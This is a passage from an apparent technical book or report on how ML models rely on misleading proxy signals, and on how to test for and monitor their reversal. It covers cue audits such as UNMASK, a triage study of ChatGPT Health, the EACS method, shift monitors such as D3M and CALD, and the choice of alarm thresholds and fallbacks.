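A developer can test for reliance on a cue without a reversed dataset, because ordinary data usually contain some examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated such a test for text classifiers in *UNMASK*. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. A model trained on these data may or may not have learned to use that correlation.

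A language model first reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that might act as cues, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. The software keeps the patterns that correlate with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. It then selects a *counter-evidence group*, the examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label. For "never", these are the sentence pairs that contain the word but are not contradictions. If the classifier labels 30% of them contradictions, compared with 10% of other pairs (both figures are invented), it probably relies on the word.

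Something else about those sentences could be responsible, so in the last step one language model rewrites the text to remove the cue while keeping the relation between the sentences, and another checks the result. If the predicted probability of a contradiction falls consistently after the edit, the classifier was using the cue.

*UNMASK* tested ten cues in this way and confirmed nine for the classifier BERT and six for a similar classifier, RoBERTa. RoBERTa did not rely on the cues for contradiction that BERT used, although both had learned from the same data. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups raised accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading sentences by up to 12.58 percentage points. In a separate test on classifiers of positive and negative reviews, *UNMASK* found no cue that the models relied on. This makes the positive results more convincing, because it shows that the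 method can return a negative one.

A counter-evidence test can show that a model relies on a cue, but not whether the cue will reverse. In the pneumonia data, the counter-evidence group for asthma would be the asthma patients who died. If a model predicted low risk for them, it would be relying on asthma, but their records would not show what happens to asthma patients at home.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an audit can get the direction of a cue wrong after the cue's correlation with the label reverses. The researchers wanted to know which visual features a model uses to classify skin lesions. They first tested their method on artificial pictures of simple shapes, where they could control the answer. During training, one feature had a positive correlation with the label and another had a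 correlation of −0.8. In the audit pictures, the second feature's correlation was positive.

An audit that only compares features with the model's outputs can easily get the direction of a feature's effect wrong. Suppose the first feature raises a model's score by 3 and the second lowers it by 1. In the new pictures the two features usually appear together, so pictures with the second feature tend to score 3 − 1 = 2 and pictures without it tend to score 0. The second feature seems to raise the score, although removing it from any picture that has it would raise the score by 1.

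In 60 trials, an audit based on such comparisons identified the true direction of the reversed feature only 18% of the time, while Janizek and colleagues' method did so 92% of the time. Their method finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the feature, then measures how a small shift in that direction changes the output. It needs access to the model's internals, and in other tests it failed on features of position, such as left and right. A developer without that access can still change the feature in the input and see how the output changes.

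### Raising the severity in steps

Sometimes nobody can say exactly what a system should answer, but everyone agrees that a more serious case should not get a weaker response. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is worth testing. The study examined OpenAI's service for answering the public's medical questions. The researchers used 60 patient descriptions written by clinicians and submitted each in 16 versions that varied race, sex, obstacles to care and misleading comments, such as a friend saying the symptoms were nothing serious.

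In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the system advised patients to seek care within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Those 64 responses covered only two medical problems, and one of them, a severe asthma attack, accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the system made no such errors in 128 responses.

The researchers also tested 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts, based on seven scenarios. The system was supposed to show a banner linking to a crisis line, but did so for only four of the 14. The banner appeared for one of the six descriptions in which the person had thought of a specific method, and for three of the other eight. Mount Sinai's announcement, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, refers to missing alerts for people with specific plans, but the study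 describes methods that people had thought of.

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe this pattern as inverted relative to clinical severity. The direction is worrying, but the numbers are small. Randomly assigning four banners to 14 descriptions would give the six more serious ones at most one banner 41% of the time. The descriptions also differed in ways other than whether they mentioned a method.

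A more controlled comparison gives stronger evidence of a fault. For one patient who had thought of a specific suicide method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his own account, and in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results. Normal results make many physical illnesses less likely, but they don't show whether a person is at risk of suicide. The comparison covers only one patient, but only the laboratory results changed, and chance is not a plausible explanation for a drop from 16 to 0.

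The tests ran from 9 to 11 January 2026. Medical Brief reports that a spokesperson has since said the model is continuously updated, so the results may not describe the current version. *Large language models for late-life depression*, a later comparison of three chatbots, suggests the difficulty is not limited to one product. It rated the crisis response as complete in 12 of 30 cases for ChatGPT, eight for Gemini and four for Doubao.

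A severity test would look for such failures systematically. The testers write a series of messages from the same imaginary person, changing one detail each time to increase the danger. Clinicians who have not seen the system's answers confirm that the messages are in order of danger. The testers then submit each message many times and check that the response never becomes less urgent as the danger increases. They should also add details that don't affect the danger, such as a normal test result, and check that these don't weaken the response.

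The test needs repeated runs because a chatbot's answers vary. Suppose a crisis banner appears in 3, 11, 16 and 7 of 20 runs at four increasing levels of severity. The fall from 16 to 7 is too large to attribute to chance, but a fall from 16 to 15 would not be. The test also needs harmless messages, because a system that showed the banner to everybody would otherwise pass.

The same test works for models that use numbers. If a tester had added asthma to an otherwise identical pneumonia patient, the predicted risk would have fallen, and doctors could then have edited the asthma term. Unlike a test on past outcomes, the test needs no records of asthma patients treated at home, but it does need experts who correctly judge which patient is in more danger. It could also reject a forecast that is correct under the usual treatment.

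### A procedure, applied to a water company

These tests can be combined into a five-step procedure. Suppose a water company has a model that chooses which districts need a repair crew each morning. The example and its numbers are invented.

To find the influential proxies, the testers change one input at a time and count how often the model's decision changes. Lowering the night-time water flow changes 30% of decisions, reducing customer complaints changes 12%, and making the pipes newer changes 8%. No other input changes more than 1%, so the testers concentrate on these three. Inputs that carry the same information, such as the flow at 2 a.m. and at 4 a.m., have to change together, or each will look unimportant.

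Testers should name the condition that makes each signal reliable. A low flow at night normally means that little water is leaking, because few people are using any. That inference holds only if water is reaching the district at its usual pressure. Similarly, a lack of complaints is reassuring only if customers are able to complain.

**Imagine that cause removed.** If a main pipe bursts before it reaches the district's meter, the flow is low because the taps have run dry. The engineers do the same for the other two signals:

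| Reassuring signal | Why it is usually reliable | What could remove the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low night flow | Full pipes with few leaks need little water | A burst main upstream empties the pipes |
| Few complaints | Customers soon report a problem | The company's phone line fails |
| New pipes | New pipes seldom crack | A supplier delivers a faulty batch |

**Building or finding such cases.** The company has records from two phone failures and one faulty batch, but very few from upstream bursts, so engineers simulate the pipe network to work out what every meter would have read if a main had burst. This is better than swapping high and low flows in old records, which could produce physically impossible combinations. Real records are better still where they exist, because they include effects the engineers didn't think of. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line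 Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, for the same reason.

**Report the results separately.**

| Test cases | Flagged, among districts that needed a crew | Flagged, among districts that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | 80% | 10% |
| Phone failure | 55% | 10% |
| Faulty batch | 64% | 10% |
| Upstream burst | 2% (4 of 200) | 10% (20 of 200) |

During a phone failure or after a faulty delivery, the model's warning weakens. It misses more problems but still flags districts with a problem more often than those without one. The warning inverts during an upstream burst, when the model flags districts without water less often than the others. If such bursts caused 1% of all faults and the model missed all of them but caught 80% of the rest, it would still catch 79.2% of faults overall.

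The company could now give the model the water pressure as an input, or send an engineer to check whenever the flow is unusually low. It should repeat the ordinary test after any change, because a change that helps with bursts can make the model less accurate on ordinary days. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) retrained two models that answer questions about images on examples in which a familiar cue misleads. As the share of such examples grew, the models improved on kinds of misleading cue not seen in training, but became less accurate on ordinary images. The water company might reasonably accept a fall from 80% to 77% on ordinary days in exchange for catching most upstream bursts, but it might not if its crews can usually find a burst within minutes by other means.

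The procedure misses any regime that nobody thinks of. During a hard frost, many residents leave a tap running slightly to keep their pipes from freezing. A high night flow then comes from districts where people have protected their pipes, and a low flow may come from districts where the pipes have already frozen. The engineers in the example listed burst mains but forgot the weather, so their report has no row for frost.

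Routinely reversing every influential signal would partly cover this gap, because testers wouldn't have to think of frost first. The company would learn how much harm a reversal of the night flow could do, and therefore where to put a fallback. But the model will do badly whenever a signal that strongly affects its decisions is reversed, so the test doesn't show which reversals are likely. Regimes can also reverse several signals together, and a model with 30 important signals has 435 pairs to test.

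Field crews, customers and engineers from colder regions could add to the list of regimes. A language model could too, just as one proposed cues for *UNMASK*. But Ravuru and Srivastava could check each proposed cue against thousands of labelled sentences, while a company that has never recorded a hard frost has to judge for itself whether a suggested regime is realistic.

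## Deciding at runtime whether to trust the signal

The water company's engineers forgot about frost, so their tests could not have revealed the problem. But a system in use receives inputs from current conditions, which may show that a signal has stopped working. The outcomes that would confirm whether it has usually arrive later or not at all. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) proposes a method that learns from past environments when to keep or drop a proxy, then decides from new inputs alone.

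### A proxy for a hidden cause

Their running example has two equations:

Y = C1 + C2 + noise

X = C1 − C2 + noise

Y is an outcome with two causes, C1 and C2. A model has measurements of C2 and X, but not of C1. X has no effect on Y but carries information about C1. In a hospital, C1 might be the severity of an infection and X a laboratory result that partly reflects it. The causes and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

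Suppose that developers fit a model on undisturbed data. Without X, the best prediction of Y is simply C2. The error is then C1 plus the noise in Y, so the mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. With X they can do better, because X + C2 equals C1 plus noise. Half of that sum is the best estimate of C1, since C1 and the noise have the same variance. The prediction becomes

C2 + 0.5 × (X + C2) = 1.5 C2 + 0.5 X.

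The remaining error consists of half of C1, half of the noise in X and all of the noise in Y, so the mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5, a quarter less than without the proxy.

If a faulty instrument adds noise of variance d to X, the model still multiplies X by 0.5, so its mean squared error rises to 1.5 + d/4 and the proxy hurts once d exceeds 2. At that point X has only weakened and still contains some information about C1. The harm comes from using the old weight, and a model that gave X less weight could still benefit from it.

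The extra noise is visible in the inputs. Ordinarily X has a variance of 3 and C2 a variance of 1, a difference of 2. Noise on X increases this difference, while noise on C2 raises both variances equally and leaves the difference unchanged. With these coefficients, X should be dropped under Zuo and Wang's formula when the difference exceeds 4 + 3m², where m is how far the average of C1 has moved. If the average has not moved, the limit is 4, which is the same as d = 2. If it has moved, the limit is higher because X is more useful, being the only input that reflects the change.

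### Learning when to drop the proxy

Developers rarely know the equations behind their data, so they have to learn such a rule from examples. Environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS; a covariate is an input) does this in four steps:

1. Pool the labelled data from all training environments and fit a separate predictor for each set of inputs. The running example has four sets: C2 alone, X alone, both, and neither.
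2. For each training environment, record a summary of the inputs, such as the spread of C2, the spread of X and their correlation. Record every predictor's error there too.
3. Train a *gate*, a small model that chooses a predictor from the summary, to make the average error of its choices as low as possible.
4. In a new environment, compute the same summary from a batch of unlabelled inputs. Then use the predictor that the gate chooses, or an average weighted by the gate.

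In the simulations, the gate was a decision tree with at most two levels of yes-or-no questions about the summary. Because training compares actual errors, it penalizes the gate only slightly for choosing a predictor that is almost as good as the best one.

Zuo and Wang tested the method in 60 environments where they shifted the mean of C1 by up to 4, or added noise with a standard deviation of up to 4 to C2 or X. The table shows mean squared errors. The reference setting had 20 training environments for each kind of disturbance, with 100 observations each.

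| Training conditions | EACS | C2 only | C2 and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference setting | 2.11 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| Disturbances at most half as large | 2.10 | 3.49 | 2.33 |
| No disturbances | 2.42 | 3.83 | 2.42 |
| 5 environments per kind, very noisy outcomes | 2.80 | 3.52 | 2.49 |
| 5 observations per environment, very noisy outcomes | 3.96 | 4.08 | 3.34 |

In the reference setting, EACS had an error 8% lower than always keeping the proxy. It did about as well when the training disturbances were only half as large as those in the test. This is encouraging because a developer may have records of small disruptions but not of a disaster. But EACS did worse than always keeping the proxy when the training data were scarce and their outcomes very noisy.

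The third row is the most important for emergencies. If X never failed in training, the gate does not learn to drop it, so EACS gives the same result as a model that always uses X. Invariant risk minimisation has a similar weakness.

A more flexible alternative, the *contextual predictor*, lets every coefficient change with the summary. In the reference setting, its error was 1.81, lower than that of EACS. But it has to learn which coefficients should stay fixed as well as how the others should change. When Zuo and Wang added eight irrelevant inputs, its error rose to 3.02, compared with 2.15 for EACS. With no disturbances in training, its error reached 3.45. This makes it risky to use in conditions far outside past experience.

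### Bike rentals and census incomes

The first application uses 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. Zuo and Wang treated each day as an environment and predicted an adjusted rental count from temperature, feels-like temperature, humidity and wind speed. These four inputs have 16 possible subsets. They trained on four fifths of the days, tested on the rest, and repeated this until every day had been in a test set.

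EACS had a mean squared error of 33.78, about 4% below the 35.08 of ordinary least squares with all four inputs. The contextual predictor's error was lower still, at 30.37. A method that uses only inputs with the same relation to the outcome in every environment found none, so it predicted the average and had an error of 47.44.

The second application predicts the logarithm of people's incomes from 1.66 million American census records, with the 50 states and Puerto Rico as environments. Here the gain almost vanished:

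| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Contextual predictor | 0.6134 |
| EACS | 0.6140 |
| Anchor regression | 0.6153 |
| Ordinary least squares | 0.6165 |

Anchor regression trades some accuracy on the training data for robustness to shifts. EACS improved on ordinary least squares by 0.4%, but its results across five rounds of testing had a standard deviation of 0.02, about eight times the gain. Some of that spread probably comes from states that are hard to predict by any method, so it does not prove that the gain is due to chance. Still, the gain is too small to justify much extra complexity.

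The contextual predictor had an error of 24.11 in Alaska when it used a simpler summary of each state, because Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states. Because the census data have 590 input columns, Zuo and Wang used a version of EACS that fits one shared predictor and gives each input a weight between 0 and 1. An unfamiliar summary can then only shrink the predictor's coefficients. This version's error in Alaska was 0.89, but ordinary least squares did better, at 0.78.

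Neither application contains a known reversal. They are evidence that adapting to ordinary differences between days or states can help a little, but they do not test how EACS would perform in an emergency.

### The case for and against using only causes

A simpler policy is to leave out every input that does not cause the outcome. A cause keeps its relation to the outcome as long as the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same, while other correlations may break. If a model uses all the causes and no other inputs, and nothing unmeasured confounds them, it has the lowest worst-case error across all shifts that preserve the mechanism.

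Experiments in two papers support this. *PRISM* (2026) presents a method for generating privacy-preserving synthetic data and tests models on data where misleading correlations from training no longer hold. Models that used the two true causes reached an AUC of about 0.72, while those that used the most strongly correlated features got 0.49, no better than guessing. *CAFE* (2026) uses approximate causal knowledge to construct features. Under controlled shifts, its performance fell a quarter to a third as much as that of the best correlation-based methods.

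Those controlled tests are set up in favour of the causal side, because the researchers left the causal mechanism intact. On census data, *CAFE* kept 91% to 95% of its performance in other states and in a later year. These results are more persuasive because nobody knew in advance what had changed.

The main argument against the policy is that models seldom include all the causes. In Zuo and Wang's reference simulation, using C2 alone was the worst of the three options because C1 was missing. Suppose the average of C1 rises by 2 while everything else stays the same. The model fitted on undisturbed data then has a mean squared error of 2.5 with the proxy X and 6 without it. Leaving out X protects the model from a faulty instrument but exposes it to changes in the hidden cause.

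*PRISM* also found that non-causal features helped when their link to the outcome held. Zuo and Wang cite work by Nastl and Hardt and by Gardner and colleagues in which causal or invariant predictors often did no better on real data than ordinarily trained models. Salaudeen and colleagues' criticism applies here because a benchmark in which a misleading correlation never breaks cannot show the benefit of avoiding it.

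A causal-only policy would not have prevented the best-known reversals either. A router limited to causes would still use light traffic and fail in a fire, and a pneumonia model limited to causes would still use asthma and give it the wrong sign. Both failures came from something the model did not measure. The policy makes most sense for a signal whose link to the outcome is known to be fragile and that can be dropped with little loss of accuracy.

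### Changes that leave no trace in the inputs

Extra noise on X can be detected because it changes the spread of X. A reversal may change nothing. Suppose the link between X and the hidden cause flips:

X = −C1 − C2 + noise

The model still predicts 1.5 C2 + 0.5 X. Its error now contains 1.5 C1, so the mean squared error is 2.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 3.5, compared with 2 for C2 alone. This is an inversion because a high X + C2 used to indicate a high C1 and now indicates a low one.

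Yet the joint distribution of the inputs, C2 and X, is unchanged, because C1 is normally distributed around zero and −C1 therefore has the same distribution. X still has a variance of 3 and a covariance of −1 with C2. EACS would compute the same summary as on an ordinary day and keep the proxy. Any other method that uses only these inputs would also keep it, however many of them it collects.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that any statistic computed only from the inputs keeps the same distribution as long as the inputs do, even if P(Y|X) changes. In the paper's tests, changing only P(Y|X) left every monitored quantity unchanged.

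Zuo and Wang prove a related result for linear causal models whose environments differ by shifted averages or added noise. The averages and covariances of the inputs are enough to identify the best predictor if disturbances that leave the same trace on the inputs also have the same effect on the outcome's average and on its covariance with the inputs. The running example breaks this condition if noise can strike C1 as well as X. With the coefficients fitted on undisturbed data, noise of variance 4 gives these errors:

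| Where the noise is added | Variance of X | Error with X | Error without X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause C1 | 7 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Proxy X | 7 | 2.5 | 2 |

The inputs have the same distribution in both rows, but the right decision is to keep X in the first and drop it in the second. When Zuo and Wang simulated such a pair, EACS's error fell between the errors of the two fixed predictors. The disturbances in their theorem do not include a flipped link, but the method fails under one for the same reason.

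In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated the problem on ten real datasets by swapping the labels of the test cases and leaving the inputs alone. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the datasets, their monitor's detection score stayed within 0.03 of its score when nothing had changed. The difference was larger on the tenth, where their sampling had also slightly altered the inputs.

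Emergencies usually leave some trace. An evacuation empties a whole neighbourhood at once, and COVID-19 raised the number of sepsis alerts. But a harmless change, such as a holiday, may leave a similar trace.

### What different monitors observe

Monitors differ mainly in the information they use, and the running example shows what each kind could detect:

| What the monitor observes | Extra noise on X | Reversed link between X and C1 | Harmless change in the inputs |
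|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Detectable | Undetectable | Often a false alarm |
| Model's confidence | Sometimes detectable | Undetectable | Sometimes a false alarm |
| Disagreement between models | Often detectable | Undetectable | Fewer false alarms |
| Delayed outcomes | Detectable, but late | Detectable, but late | No alarm |
| Independent signal of the regime | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause | Depends on the signal |

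A model's confidence is a poor guide when the model relies on a misleading cue. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained classifiers to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, then tested them on landscapes without any birds. The classifiers labelled 94% of the water scenes as waterbirds. A score based on the model's outputs, meant to flag unfamiliar pictures, wrongly accepted 60% of the landscapes when background and bird were uncorrelated in training, and 74% when they matched 90% of the time. Results varied by about 12 points between runs, so that increase alone is weak evidence, but for one set of unrelated pictures the error rose more clearly, from 20% to 57%.

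Disagreement between models is more promising. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present a monitor called D3M. It replaces the last layer of a neural network with a range of plausible layers and samples many versions of the model from it. For each batch of new inputs, D3M finds the version that differs most often from the main model's predictions. If that rate is unusually high compared with ordinary batches, it raises an alarm. With false alarms on ordinary data held below 10%, it detected harmful shifts at these rates:

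| Test | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Newly collected photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Lymph node images from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

Results on the heart data varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 to 33 percentage points. Larger batches generally help, as *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) also found for satellite images, but they take longer to fill. D3M relies on plausible models disagreeing on the inputs that harm accuracy. If a reversal affects all the models alike, they will agree on the wrong answer.

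*When to Trust a PFN* describes CALD, a monitor for models that make predictions from tables of data. CALD briefly retrains the last part of a model to predict labelled ordinary cases correctly while contradicting its own predictions on the new batch. If the new batch resembles the ordinary cases, these goals conflict and the error on the ordinary cases stays high. If the batch is very different, the model can achieve both, so an unusually low error triggers the alarm.

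Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 shifts, seven of which lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. The better of its two versions detected six of these harmful shifts at least 99% of the time and the seventh 71% of the time. Its false alarm rate on the harmless shifts ranged from 0% on one to 100% on two others.

CALD also guarantees a limit on false alarms. With a 5% target and 50 ordinary batches for calibration, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. This guarantee holds only if the monitor's settings are fixed in advance and new ordinary batches come from the same distribution as the calibration batches, which a holiday or a change in the weather could prevent. The researchers used shifted data to help choose the settings behind the detection rates above, so the guarantee does not cover those results.

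### Using outcomes and outside information

Outcomes can reveal a reversal that doesn't change the inputs. In the running example, the correlation between Y − C2 and X + C2 is 0.5 on ordinary days and −0.5 after the link flips. With 20 outcomes, the sign of the measured correlation would be right about 99% of the time. In the empty road case, though, collecting 20 outcomes would require 20 trips into the evacuated zone.

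Early or partial outcomes reduce that drawback. In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) studied a model that ranks up to 100 American stocks by their expected returns, mainly over the next 20 trading days. A second model estimated how wrong each ranking was likely to be. Pooling those estimates hardly distinguished good days from bad ones, with an AUC of about 0.55. A monitor that used returns from part of the forecast period reached an AUC of 0.796. Similarly, a car turning round at a roadblock could give a routing system evidence of a problem long before anyone records an accident.

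The same pooling method achieved an AUC of 0.955 on 10,000 blurred or otherwise damaged photographs, but the AUC fell to exactly 0.5 when Sanderink changed the labels instead of the pictures. This supports the theoretical limit. The financial results, however, are simulations on past prices from one group of stocks.

When outcomes are hard to obtain, a monitor can combine a few of them with many unlabelled inputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to supply artificial labels and a small set of true labels to correct the resulting error estimate. Suppose the error rate on the unlabelled inputs is 8% according to the artificial labels. On 200 cases with true labels, the error rate is 13% using the true labels and 7% using the artificial ones. The corrected estimate is 8% + (13%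 − 7%) = 14%. The method limits false alarms without assuming that the artificial labels are accurate. In a reversal they may be badly wrong, so the warning would have to come from the true labels.

With an independent signal of the regime, a system doesn't have to wait for outcomes. An official evacuation alert gives a router direct information about R in the regime formula, even if the traffic data look normal. The signal has to arrive in time, which the closure feeds in Los Angeles often did not. It also has to track what makes the model fail. Sanderink tested the VIX, an index of expected volatility in the American stock market, as a warning that the ranking model was unreliable. Its AUC was 0.449 over the whole period, slightly worse than guessing. It raised false alarms in three turbulent periods when the model was making money, because market turmoil was not what made the model fail.

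### Setting the alarm threshold

When emergencies are rare, even a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an emergency occurs on one day in 1,000, and a monitor that checks once a day detects 90% of them. In 10,000 days it detects nine of the ten emergencies. It also raises about 500 false alarms on the 9,990 ordinary days, so only 1.8% of its alarms are real.

A second monitor with the same rates would help if its mistakes were independent. The two would then raise an alarm together in about eight emergencies and on 25 ordinary days, so about one joint alarm in four would be real. But two monitors that use the same traffic data will often make the same mistakes, because a busy Friday can trigger both. An alert from the fire service is a better second source.

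A low probability does not mean that operators should ignore the alarm. If P is the probability that an alarm is real, acting on it is worthwhile when

P × harm prevented in an emergency > (1 − P) × harm done by a false alarm.

If an alarm has a 1.8% chance of being real, acting on it is worthwhile only if the harm prevented would be more than about 55 times the harm of a false alarm. If a false alarm delays 2,000 drivers by three minutes each, a total of 100 hours, the break-even point is about 5,500 hours of delay, or 230 days. Preventing one death would easily exceed that.

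The threshold itself involves the same comparison. The table gives three invented settings for the monitor over 10,000 days:

| Setting | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1 of 10 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Medium | 3 of 10 | 50 | 12% |
| Strict | 6 of 10 | 5 | 44% |

Switching from the medium to the sensitive setting prevents two misses but adds 450 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 225 times as harmful as a false alarm. Switching from strict to medium prevents three misses and adds 45 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 15 times as harmful. The medium setting is best when the ratio is between 15 and 225. This calculation assumes that every false alarm is equally harmful, but in practice the harm may grow, because people who have answered 50 false alarms respond more slowly to the next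 one.

Sometimes no threshold works well. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tested monitors on data with natural drift. In two of its settings, thresholds calibrated on shuffled data gave false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs. Recalibrating them on the drifting data removed the false alarms but left the monitors almost unable to detect the fault the researchers had introduced. Better information would help such a monitor more than a better threshold.

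### What to do after an alarm

**Dropping the proxy** is often the easiest response if developers have already trained a model without it. In the running example, this limits the mean squared error to 2 if the link has reversed, but adds 0.5 to the error if the alarm was false. If p is the probability of a reversal, keeping the proxy gives an average error of 1.5 + 2p, so dropping it is better when p exceeds 25%.

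At exactly 25%, averaging the two predictors gives an average error of 1.875, compared with 2 for either alone. This is a reason for EACS to average its predictors instead of choosing one when the evidence is unclear. In the bike-sharing study, averaging had the best cross-validation score in every round. If outcomes confirm the reversal, changing the signal's sign to predict 0.5 C2 − 0.5 X brings the error back to 1.5, because an inverted signal contains as much information as before.

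**Widening the uncertainty** keeps the prediction but warns users that it may be wrong. In the example, the model's 95% range is ±2.4 on ordinary days. After the reversal, that range contains the outcome only 80% of the time, and it would have to grow to ±3.7 to reach 95% again. Widening the range helps a doctor who will order another test when the range is wide, but not a router that always picks the road with the lowest estimated travel time.

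Acting on uncertainty can also discard the most useful predictions. Sanderink found that reducing positions in proportion to the model's uncertainty was counterproductive, because that uncertainty was highest for the stocks the model ranked very high or very low, and those stocks produced its profits. Slightly reducing only the most uncertain 15% of positions avoided much of this problem.

**Handing over to a person** brings in information that the system does not have. It works if somebody is available, has time to decide and can reach the system. Waymo's remote staff could not keep up with requests during the San Francisco power cut. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks. An emergency can therefore remove the fallback when it is needed, so developers should choose in advance what the system does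 if nobody answers.

Stopping is safe only if the system can stop somewhere safe. A hospital can pause sepsis alerts and go back to its usual checks. During an outage in San Francisco, other drivers had to swerve around Waymo cars that had stopped in intersections, Fortune reported. Later, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Pulling over was much better than stopping in intersections, but hundreds of parked cars could still obstruct an evacuation on a narrow road.

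Stopping can hurt performance even when the monitor is good. In Sanderink's simulations, a rule based on the model's recent results halted trading on 47% of days, and 80% of those were bad days for the model. Yet the strategy's Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) was 1.88 with the monitor and 2.73 without it. The worst loss during crises was only slightly smaller with the monitor, at 6.7% instead of 7.4%.

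The right threshold therefore depends on the fallback. Suppose a missed emergency does 300 times as much harm as a brief false warning on a driver's screen. By the figures in the table, the warning should use the sensitive setting. If a false alarm that shuts down the whole service does 30 times as much harm as a false warning, then a missed emergency is only 10 times as harmful as a false shutdown, and the shutdown should use the strict setting. An operator can use both settings, showing a warning when the evidence is weak and shutting down the service only when the evidence is strong.
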